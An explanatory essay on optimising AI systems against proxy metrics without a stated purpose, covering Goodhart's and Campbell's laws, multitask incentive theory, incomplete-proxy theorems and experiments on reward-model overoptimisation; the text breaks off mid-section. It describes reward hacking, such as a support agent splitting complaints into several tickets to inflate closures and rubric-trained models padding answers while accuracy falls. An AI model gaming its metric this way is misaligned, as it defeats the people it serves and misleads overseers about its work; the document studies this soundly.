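# Optimising AI systems for speed and output without specifying their purpose: consequences and remedies

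## What it means to optimise a system whose purpose is not stated

Optimising an AI system means adjusting it, usually over many rounds, to raise some number, such as tests passed, tasks finished in an hour, clicks, or good ratings from the people who read its answers. A team can improve that number a great deal without ever writing down what the system is for. The problem this causes is older than modern AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of it in 1960, and in the 1970s an economist and a psychologist each encountered it in the use of official statistics. AI researchers mostly discuss it as *misspecification*, a mismatch between what developers want from a system and what they train it to do.

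### The support desk

Suppose a company uses an AI agent for customer support. Each customer message opens a ticket, and the agent writes the replies and closes the tickets. The company runs the support desk to solve customers' problems. That is the system's *purpose*, the result its builders or users would recognise as the reason it exists. But the company rewards tickets closed per hour. This is the *objective*, the quantity that training, instructions or selection push the system to increase.

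Tickets closed per hour is also a *metric*, a number by which people judge a system or a team. A company can track a metric for years, but it becomes an objective only when someone starts optimising a system to improve it. This one measures *throughput*, the amount of work finished per unit of time. It does not measure how good the work was. Patience with an upset customer and candour about a fault in the product are *unmeasured qualities* in this case, because the company values them but no metric in use records them.

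The company counts closures because solved problems are hard to count, which makes closures a *proxy* for the purpose. The proxy is reasonable, since a customer whose problem is solved has no reason to keep the ticket open, and closures and solved problems usually rise and fall together. But the agent can also close a ticket without solving the problem, by pasting in a link to a help page or by marking the ticket "resolved" and leaving the customer to write again. How much this matters depends on the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard the company pushes to increase closures, whether through longer training, a wider search among versions of the agent, or stronger incentives.

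Proxies can mislead even people who have thought hard about what they want. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe an attempt to find which entries in a medical record best predict a stroke. Accidental injuries and colonoscopies ranked near the top, which makes no medical sense. The researchers had billing codes for strokes rather than data on the strokes themselves, and a patient gets such a code only by reaching a doctor, affording the visit and receiving the right tests. The model had therefore largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

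### How a model comes to have an objective

Developers set a modern language model's objective in stages of training, not by typing in a goal such as "close tickets". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these stages. In *pre-training*, developers run the model over a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections so that it predicts the text better. In *post-training*, they shape the model for use, partly by training it to imitate good examples and partly through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people who say which of two answers they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict those preferences and do the scoring at scale. For mathematics and code,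 the score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Each stage has its own objective, and according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), this layering compensates for the difficulty of capturing everything in a single function.

For work with no simple right answer, developers increasingly write a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and have another model mark each answer against it. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) give the usual formula, in which the weights of the criteria an answer meets are added up, with negative weights for bad behaviour, and the total is divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose the support agent's rubric gives 5 for an accurate answer, 3 for a courteous tone, and minus 4 for closing the ticket before the customer has replied. An accurate, courteous answer that closes the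 ticket early earns (5 + 3 − 4) / 8, or 0.5. If nobody thought to include the criterion about early closing, the same answer earns 1, the maximum.

Grading mistakes seem to do limited damage. When Plesner and colleagues trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks, one inexpensive grader gave results that were on average about one point in a hundred below those of the best grader tested, although some weak graders left a model worse than before training. But the stronger models that judged the final results also worked from rubrics, so the experiment tested the effect of grading listed criteria badly, not the effect of leaving criteria out.

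Written instructions also shape a system's behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the post-training of Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) as aiming at behaviour in line with the values in a published "constitution", and it also pays workers to choose between answers. A company that builds a support agent on someone else's model may do no training. It writes instructions, tries several versions, and keeps the one with the best figures. Selecting a version this way is also optimisation, and it can make closures per hour the objective without anyone having decided that it should be.

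### Unstated, unmeasured and mislearned purposes

The purpose can be lost at different points along this route. It may be *unstated*, as when the company buys the agent to "deal with the backlog" without settling whether a refund counts as solving a problem, or what to do with a customer whose problem has no solution. It may be *unmeasured*, as when the team writes in the design document that the desk exists to solve problems, but trains the agent on closures because the ticketing software counts those. Or it may be *mislearned*, even if the company asks customers a week later whether the problem is gone and rewards only a yes. If refunds happened to settle nearly every case in the training data, the agent may have learned to give refunds, and will keep giving them to people who need a repair.

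Researchers call the mislearned case *goal misgeneralisation*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats the standard illustration, a video-game agent that is rewarded only for collecting a coin. The reward matches the designers' wish exactly, but during training collecting the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces such cases to training data that fit more than one goal, which suggests more varied data as a partial remedy.

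More data will not repair an objective that was wrong from the start. Both papers put that problem under a single heading (*goal misspecification* in one, *specification gaming* in the other), and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that it is often due to under-specification. There is a case for splitting the problem, because the remedies differ. An unmeasured purpose needs a better metric, but when the purpose is unstated, someone must first decide what they want, because until then nobody can tell a better metric from a worse one. The distinction is blurred because a training algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* points out, and high-level human goals are hard to express that precisely. A purpose that is clear in English may therefore be only partly stated in the function used for training. The subject here is mainly the unstated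 and the unmeasured purpose, since mislearned purposes have their own research literature.

### Wiener's argument for getting the purpose right beforehand

The company can watch the agent and correct it when something goes wrong, but only if it understands in time what the agent is doing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the view that people must always control machines because nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. Checkers programs at the time could already beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and learning. Machines also act faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so a person may understand what a machine was doing only long after it has finished, when criticism is no use.

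Nor is it enough to have an off switch. People act on feedback, and Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. The owner may not know that it is time to switch off. Where people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine is running, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it". (In the vocabulary above, the purpose put into the machine is the objective.)

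His war-game example concerns a machine that learns when to push the button in a push-button war. Its designers can't train it on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably destroy humanity first. They have to use a war game, which needs rules for who wins. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the nation. This would not be a malfunction, because the machine is good at the game and the rules were the only account of the purpose that anyone gave it.

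In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, and is close to drowning when the master returns. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to search the master's library for the spell that stops the broom, he might have drowned before finding it. A remedy helps only if it can be found in time. In Wiener's next example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

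The bottle factory is the closest of these to the support desk, but it fits the rest of the argument a little awkwardly because nothing in it happens too fast. Six months is ample time to stop a bottling line. The more likely obstacle is that output, the figure used to run the factory, looks excellent throughout. People can therefore lose the chance to intervene either because a system acts too fast or because no figure shows the harm. An agent that closes tickets without solving problems could run for a long time for the second reason. Wiener's conclusion is also conditional. Where people can see the damage early and undo it easily, they can start from a rough statement of the purpose and correct it as they go.

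### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A metric can track a purpose for years and stop tracking it once people use the metric to guide decisions. Charles Goodhart saw this as an adviser at the Bank of England. Around 1970 he helped to show that the amount of money in the British economy had a stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue that it could drop its direct limits on bank lending and rely on interest rates instead. The new policy began in 1971, and in 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than that relationship predicted.

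Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, put much of the blame on the new rules, under which banks competed so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. He also noticed that, across developed countries, the relation that broke down worst was almost always the one for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, and it became known as *Goodhart's law*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the usual wording, which says that any regular pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

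The version of Goodhart's law most people know came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law in 1996 and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on the auditing of British universities. Thomas and Uminsky observe that training a deep-learning model is, by definition, making a measure the target. The law describes a tendency, so this is a good reason to expect trouble but not proof of it in any given case. Many models trained on imperfect rewards are useful.

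*Campbell's law* comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate public programmes. It holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" will bear on the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives Campbell priority over Goodhart and treats their discoveries as independent. Campbell's law differs slightly from Goodhart's in that the activity being measured gets worse, in addition to the indicator becoming uninformative. In the support desk example, the company no longer knows how the desk is doing, and the desk also gives poorer support.

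### Four ways for a proxy to come apart from its purpose

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind such effects. In their basic set-up, a decision-maker cares about a goal G, can observe only a proxy M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M.

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, M = G + noise, so selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and favourable noise. If G and the noise follow bell curves of equal spread centred on zero, an option that scores 10 on the proxy has an expected true value of 5. The version of the support agent with the most closures in a trial week is probably a good one that also drew an easy batch of tickets. This is the mildest variant because selection still helps, though by less than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of drafting basketball players on height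 alone, calls it the easiest to beat because one can discount the score for the expected luck, though a gap between score and true value remains for any inexact metric.

The *extremal* variant appears when selection pushes the proxy beyond the range in which anyone checked it. The relationship between the proxy and the goal may have been a simplification that was accurate enough in ordinary conditions, or the world may work differently at the extreme. A wind gauge that is accurate in a breeze but reads too low in gales beyond its design limit will mislead anyone who uses it to predict storm damage. Similarly, a support agent who works faster at around ten closures an hour is mostly a more competent one, but at four hundred an hour an agent can go faster only by not reading the messages. *Embedded Agency* rates this variant as harder to foresee because the relationship can change abruptly.

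In the *causal* variant, the decision-maker breaks the link between the metric and the goal by acting on the metric directly. A teacher who alters the grades raises the metric without teaching anyone anything. Similarly, the company might notice that satisfied customers seldom reopen their tickets and remove the "reopen" button. It could then have a record month for closures without solving any more problems than before.

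The *adversarial* variant needs a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here, along with the story, possibly only a legend, that colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. On the support desk, the agent splits one complaint into four tickets and closes each one. We would call this cheating if a human employee did it, but a trained agent can do it without intending to cheat. If it once splits a complaint by accident and the reward goes up, training makes the next split more likely.

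## How effort leaves the qualities that are not measured

An AI support agent can let customers down without splitting tickets or using any other trick. It has limited computation to spend on each message, and customers have limited patience for reading replies. Any computation or patience used to close a ticket quickly can't be used to find out what went wrong. In the early 1990s, economists worked out how this kind of trade-off affects human employees, and the same reasoning underlies two more recent models of AI.

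### Paying for one task out of several

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a *principal*, who wants work done, and an *agent*, who does it and divides attention among several tasks. Earlier models had mostly given the agent a single task, so tying pay more closely to results increased effort but made the agent's income riskier. With several tasks, pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. A factory worker paid a fixed amount per item may make more items of lower quality. If inspectors check quality, the worker may neglect the shared machines instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was a debate at the time over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

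How strongly should the principal reward the task that can be measured? Suppose the measurement is exact and nobody can measure the other task at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay then reduces to

a₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The C terms describe how the agent's cost of working changes with effort, and their ratio is how much unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If an extra hour of either kind of teaching is worth 1, and a teacher gives up half an hour of discussion for each extra hour of test drill, the best reward rate is 0.5. If the teacher gives up a full hour, the best rate is zero. It can therefore be best not to reward performance on a perfectly accurate metric, because the extra effort is taken from equally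 valuable work that is not measured.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a starker result for home renovation, where the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality. A homeowner can easily check whether a contractor finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is courteous or pays attention to detail. They assume that a job done with no care is worthless, and any bonus for punctuality would shift all the contractor's effort away from care. The result depends on the contractor being willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the owner wishes, since otherwise a fixed fee would buy nothing.

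When an employer can separate the tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the others to a second worker, with weak incentives. A company could score one AI agent on how many requests it closes and let it handle only password resets, while a different agent or a person deals with complaints. But the company can't separate speed from care within a single reply, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that quantity and quality can't be separated in piecework either.

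Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers traded quality for quantity, though the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat wage. In an earlier version of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) reported a large rise in quantity and a sharp fall in quality for the flat-wage group. Workers on piece rates produced only slightly more, with no effect on quality. The bonus may have changed little for them because they already had a reason to work fast.

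### A proxy that leaves some attributes out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before. Their model describes a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. The person's *utility*, the overall value they place on the state, rises with each attribute. The attributes all draw on a limited resource, so once it is used up, increasing one means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

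The person gives an AI system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The system then changes the world in small steps until the proxy reaches the highest value the constraint allows. If there is no highest value, the proxy keeps rising. The system gives no weight to the attributes the proxy omits.

Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute, such as community well-being, were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource without changing the proxy, which does not include it. Using that resource on an attribute the proxy does include would raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

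Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this is unsurprising and that the final state may not even be bad. If the floor for courtesy is a curt but accurate reply, the company may be happy with it. Theorem 2 covers the cases in which the outcome is bad. A state counts as acceptable if it is possible and its utility reaches a chosen level, however low. The theorem requires the set of acceptable states to be *compact* for every such level, which means, in plain words, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. Under this condition, optimising any fixed proxy that omits something eventually takes the person's utility below the chosen level, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true for every level, so the loss has no limit.

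The proof uses the same swap. Compactness guarantees that one of the acceptable states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can lower an omitted attribute a little, raise one in the proxy, and score higher than any acceptable state. Any optimisation method that keeps raising the proxy score must therefore eventually move to an unacceptable state, however clever the method is.

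The condition is also necessary for the guarantee. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy and a path along which the proxy rises as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. They also show that compactness follows from diminishing returns and some technical conditions. Diminishing returns are a fairly ordinary assumption about things people want. The more of an attribute there already is, the less value another unit of the resource spent on it adds, and that added value must eventually shrink towards zero.

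### Worked example: a recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers build a proxy from revenue and engagement quality alone.

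The platform begins with high diversity and well-being. The starting values below, and how they change, are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimisation is beneficial at first. Cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the resource (49 minus 36), enough to raise revenue from 1 to about 3.7. Once all four attributes stand at 5, further exchanges increasingly harm users. Between the last two rows, the proxy gains 0.14 while total value falls by 1.86. Someone watching only the proxy would see improvement throughout, and would correctly remember that the early improvement was good for everyone.

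The total stops falling at 14.1. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only above zero, so the example does not quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. Pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. For the loss to be unlimited, making an already miserable community more miserable would have to keep increasing profit, and the lower limit on well-being would have to be low enough for this to continue.

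### Effective weights and the distortion index

In the recommender model, the omitted attributes have no influence on the system. This is too pessimistic for a language model, which has learned some tendency towards accuracy and courtesy from its training data and may keep part of it when a company rewards it for speed. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) allows for this in a model based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's.

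An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, with diminishing returns on each. The principal gives quality *i* a true weight wᵢ. The evaluation covers only K of the qualities, fewer than N, and gives each of those a reward weight rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1, the *alignment gap*, expresses how far the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation and not the principal's real preferences. The agent then behaves as though it had these *effective weights*:

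- for a measured quality, λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- for an unmeasured quality, (1 − λ)wᵢ

The (1 − λ) part corresponds to the teacher's own willingness to teach what is not on the test. A quality's *distortion index* is its effective weight divided by its true weight. The index is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never receive more effort than under the ideal division and normally receive less, and that total value falls short of the ideal.

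Take an agent that writes software for a company that values speed and correctness equally but measures only speed. Set both true weights and the reward weight on speed to 1, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The effective weight is then 1 for speed and 1 − λ for correctness. The agent has found its preferred division when moving a little effort either way gains nothing, which happens when

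effort on correctness / effort on speed = (1 − λ)²

With a gap of 0.5, this ratio is 0.25, so the agent puts 80% of its effort into speed and 20% into correctness. With a gap of 0.9, the ratio is 0.01 and the split is 99 to 1, compared with an ideal of 50 to 50.

Total value falls less than these splits suggest. With a budget of 1, the ideal total is 1.41. It drops to 1.34 at a gap of 0.5 (a 5% loss) and to 1.09 at a gap of 0.9 (a 23% loss), while correctness alone drops by 37% and 86% at the same gaps. The gain in speed makes up for much of the lost correctness, which is fine if the company values the two equally and can exchange one for the other, but not if the software runs a hospital pump.

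Wang and Huang propose calculating the index before releasing a system. Developers would ask experts for the true weights, calculate from the reward model how strongly its score responds to each quality, and rank the qualities by their index. One of their examples is flattery. If raters cannot tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward model gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the index shows this in advance.

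However, Wang and Huang also treat an index of 1 as a dividing line, with too much effort going to measured qualities above it and too little to those below. The software example contradicts this, because speed has an index of exactly 1 but takes 80% of the effort instead of 50%. With only two qualities, speed must gain whatever correctness loses, even if speed's reward weight is well below its true weight. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others.

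In practice, the calculation also needs a list of qualities and a true weight for each, and a company that has not stated its purpose has no true weights to enter.

### More tools and more things to check

Software agents increasingly work with tools such as web browsers, databases and email accounts. Wang and Huang argue that each tool adds at least one quality to check (does the agent use it correctly?) and that many pairs of tools add another (does the agent pass the result of one properly to the next?). If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 100 tools bring 5,050. A team that runs five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 with 10 tools, and 500 of the 5,050 with 100. Wang and Huang prove that the covered share shrinks towards zero whenever the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They expect budgets to grow this slowly in normal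 practice, because connecting a new tool takes about the same work each time, whereas testing it against all the existing tools takes more work with each one added.

They also conclude that the harm grows without bound, but this does not follow. Their proof relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, which they never establish, and in a larger version of the software example the loss shrinks instead. If the gap stays at 0.5 and speed remains the only measured quality, but unmeasured qualities are added until there are a hundred, each with a true weight of 1, speed takes about 4% of the effort, against an ideal of 1%. Total value is then 0.5% below the ideal, compared with 5% when there was one unmeasured quality.

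If the company instead raises the reward weight on speed to 101, equal to the sum of all the true weights, speed takes 99% of the effort and about 80% of the value is lost. Measuring only a few qualities does the most harm when the company also rewards them very heavily. Counting qualities can also mislead because many pairs of tools may matter very little to anyone.

A single score for the whole job, without a list of criteria, would be enough if the judge valued everything as the principal does. Wang and Huang argue that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the judge, and so leaves almost everything else uncontrolled. In their own equations, though, a quality loses effort when it has no weight in the reward, and a single score can give weight to every quality at once. The difficulty is finding a judge that notices everything that matters.

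### Worse than the ideal, or worse than nothing

Wang and Huang measure distortion against an ideal agent, so a badly distorted system can still be well worth having. In their software example, an agent with a gap of 0.9 still produces a total of 1.09, compared with zero without an agent. A bigger budget improves both its speed and its correctness, although it would need about fifty times the budget to match the ideal agent's correctness.

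Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare outcomes with the state of the world before optimisation began, so a loss in their model means that people would have been better off leaving the system switched off. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) judge harm similarly, against the value people had before deploying any AI. For an electricity grid, that baseline is the value of running it as people do now. Marklund and colleagues think it is unclear whether the scenarios Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe would be easy to avoid.

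Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies only when the qualities compete for a resource that has run out. If the recommender platform begins with all four attributes at 1, using only 4 of its 100 units, optimising the same proxy still drives diversity and well-being to zero, but the total rises from 4 to 14.1. The loss also depends on how low each unmeasured quality can fall. A company can raise that minimum without measuring the quality, for example by preventing the agent from closing a ticket until the customer confirms the fix. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating it during optimisation can avoid the loss.

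The weakness of Wang and Huang's model is that it takes the size of the alignment gap as given, although they propose estimating it by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The model therefore leaves out how training changes the gap, which a developer would badly want to know. If rewarding speed widens it, an agent that splits its effort 80 to 20 today may be moving towards 99 to 1. Correctness could also recover without anyone finding a way to measure it, if better training narrows the gap.

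Experiments on language models have found some unmeasured qualities to be worse after training than before. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical questions, with rubrics as the reward. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Other AI models, which did not see the rubric, then compared answers from before and after training on seven-point scales. Completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 86% of the questions, but judges without it preferred the original on 78%. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they have not shown what causes this pattern.

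A second experiment, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), also used medical training with rubrics, which raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had written and that training did not use. Told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters. One of the physicians' criteria for this case was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text. The model had plenty of room to write, so the resource that ran out was probably the reader's attention.

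The same experiment suggests that effort can also leave qualities that are measured. When the judge gave one score for the whole list instead of adding up points for each item, with every criterion worded the same, appropriateness after training was 36.7 instead of 26.0. When points are added up, a model can miss the most important decision and make up the points with easy extras, so it can neglect a measured quality if others earn as many points for less effort. The improvement also gives some support to using a single judge, though the result was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

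### When qualities support each other

All this assumes that qualities compete, or are what economists call *substitutes*. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines substitutes in the standard way, as tasks where effort on one makes further effort on another harder. Tasks are *complements* if effort on one makes effort on the other easier. For example, a programmer who keeps code well organised will usually find it easier to make the code pass its tests.

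Complements have the opposite effect in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ becomes negative, so the second term raises the best rate of pay. If each extra hour of test drill led a teacher to spend an extra half hour on discussion, the best rate would be 1.5, more than the drill is worth by itself. The principal should reward the measured task generously because this also increases effort on the unmeasured one.

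Wang and Huang accept that effort on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They argue that this weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as some unmeasured quality is imperfectly correlated with all the measured ones. The benefit could still be large enough to leave that quality better than before training, and a company might well be content with that.

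Something like this may have happened in one part of the rubric experiments. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares the same kind of training in four fields. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers have not established why, but suggest that models trained on writing may work new material into the text, while the others add it at the end. If so, adding material to meet the rubric would also improve the writing, at least within the range they tested.

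A team can't tell from the rewarded metric whether the qualities of its work compete or support each other, because the metric rises in both cases. It has to check some of the work for the unrewarded qualities before and after it increases the pressure, and keep the results out of the reward. Hong and colleagues used undisclosed inspectors to make these checks in the factories.

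## Why stronger optimisation makes a small error in the target worse

The recommender's proxy left out two of the four things its designers cared about. A metric with a much smaller fault, which matches the purpose in nearly every case examined, can also lead a system away from that purpose if it is optimised hard enough. Whether it does depends largely on how big the metric's rarest errors are.

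Researchers usually study this in a set-up like Manheim and Garrabrant's, where a decision-maker keeps only the candidates, such as answers or versions of an agent, whose metric M exceeds a threshold. Stronger optimisation means a higher threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant write M = G + ξ, where G is how well a candidate serves the purpose and ξ is the discrepancy between M and G.

### When half the gain is real

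The mildest case is the regressional variant, in which the error is pure chance. If the true quality G and the error ξ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1), a candidate that scores M = 4 has an expected G of 2, so on average half of the apparent gain is real. A true quality of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a true quality of 4 with no error, because on a bell curve one very extreme value is much rarer than two moderately extreme ones.

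Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both averages are zero, it is

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

where Var is the variance, the square of the spread. If the errors have half the spread of the goal, 80% of the gain is real. The share is the same at every score, so a candidate with M = 8 in the first example has an expected G of 4. More pressure therefore keeps helping.

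### When the gain disappears

The next example keeps the same goal but changes the errors. A company is choosing among versions of its support agent, and its metric is exact except that one version in a thousand triggers a fault in the ticketing software, which adds 10 to that version's score. The figures are illustrative.

| Lowest score the company accepts | Versions that reach it | Their average true quality |
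|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.23% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.00 |

The company does well with the bar at 2, but with the bar at 5, almost every version that qualifies does so because of the fault, and is no better on average than one picked at random. Yet across all the versions, the metric has a correlation of 0.95 with true quality, where 1 would be perfect. That figure mostly reflects ordinary candidates rather than the extraordinary ones that hard optimisation selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly finds that a language model's performance depends more on how accurate the reward is among the best responses than on its overall accuracy.

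The fault in this example always adds 10, so a company that raised the bar to 12 would again choose good versions, from among the faulty ones. This recovery may not happen if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors become rare only slowly as their size increases. Earthquake losses are roughly like this, since the losses from one bad year can exceed those from decades of ordinary years. When the errors are heavy-tailed and the goal is not, a very high M nearly always combines an enormous ξ with an ordinary G.

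*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this. If the errors are independent of the goal and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the goal's expected value returns to its unoptimised average as the selection threshold rises. If the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, and the goal has no upper limit, its expected value rises without limit.

### No, benign, weak and strong Goodhart

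El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, sorted these outcomes by asking whether M and G are still correlated among the top-scoring candidates. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if that correlation falls to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and *strong* if it turns negative, which makes further optimisation harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a *benign* form and based their definitions mainly on the expected value of the goal:

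| Form | As the bar on M rises | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M stays informative and G reaches its maximum | G heavy-tailed, ξ light-tailed, the two independent |
| Benign | M stops being informative among the top candidates, but G still reaches its maximum | Both light-tailed |
| Weak | G stays below some level short of its maximum | G light-tailed, ξ heavy-tailed, the two independent |
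| Strong | G falls to its minimum | G light-tailed, ξ heavy-tailed, with the largest errors where G is lowest (proved for one example) |

If both are heavy-tailed and independent, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. The two bell curves above produce the benign form, though it sounds paradoxical. Nearly all the candidates that pass a very high threshold score only just above it, so the small differences between their scores are mostly noise, but the group as a whole is excellent.

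The two papers use the word "strong" differently. When a goal has a fixed maximum and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the expected value of the goal climbs as the bar rises, then drops sharply and ends at the unoptimised average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this case strong because the correlation is negative during the drop, but it is weak under the 2025 definitions because the goal ends at its average rather than its minimum.

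El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of ρ, their limit is the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. That is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9, the top 14% at 0.99, and the top 1% at 0.99995. Their formula for errors that follow a bell curve implies that a metric with a correlation of 0.99 remains useful until one selects about one candidate in 50 billion. A team that knows only the correlation can't tell which kind of error it has.

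A simulated recommender whose users' tastes drift towards whatever it shows them illustrates the danger. The test used to choose among 100,000 versions of the recommender underestimates this drift, though its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version with the highest test score, 61,099, has a true score of 986, while the highest true score among all the versions is 56,539.

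Gains can also reverse without heavy tails. An agent that gets faster by taking less care has its largest errors where its quality is lowest, so ξ and G are no longer independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that bell-curve errors remain benign even then, but only if the goal varies more than the errors do. If bell-curve errors have twice the spread of the goal and a correlation of −0.75 with it, their formula gives a loss of a quarter of a point in true quality for every extra point on the metric.

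### The experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect carefully in language models. Tracking how true quality changes as optimisation increases takes a very large number of human judgements, which would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It compared and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the gold model to score the results.

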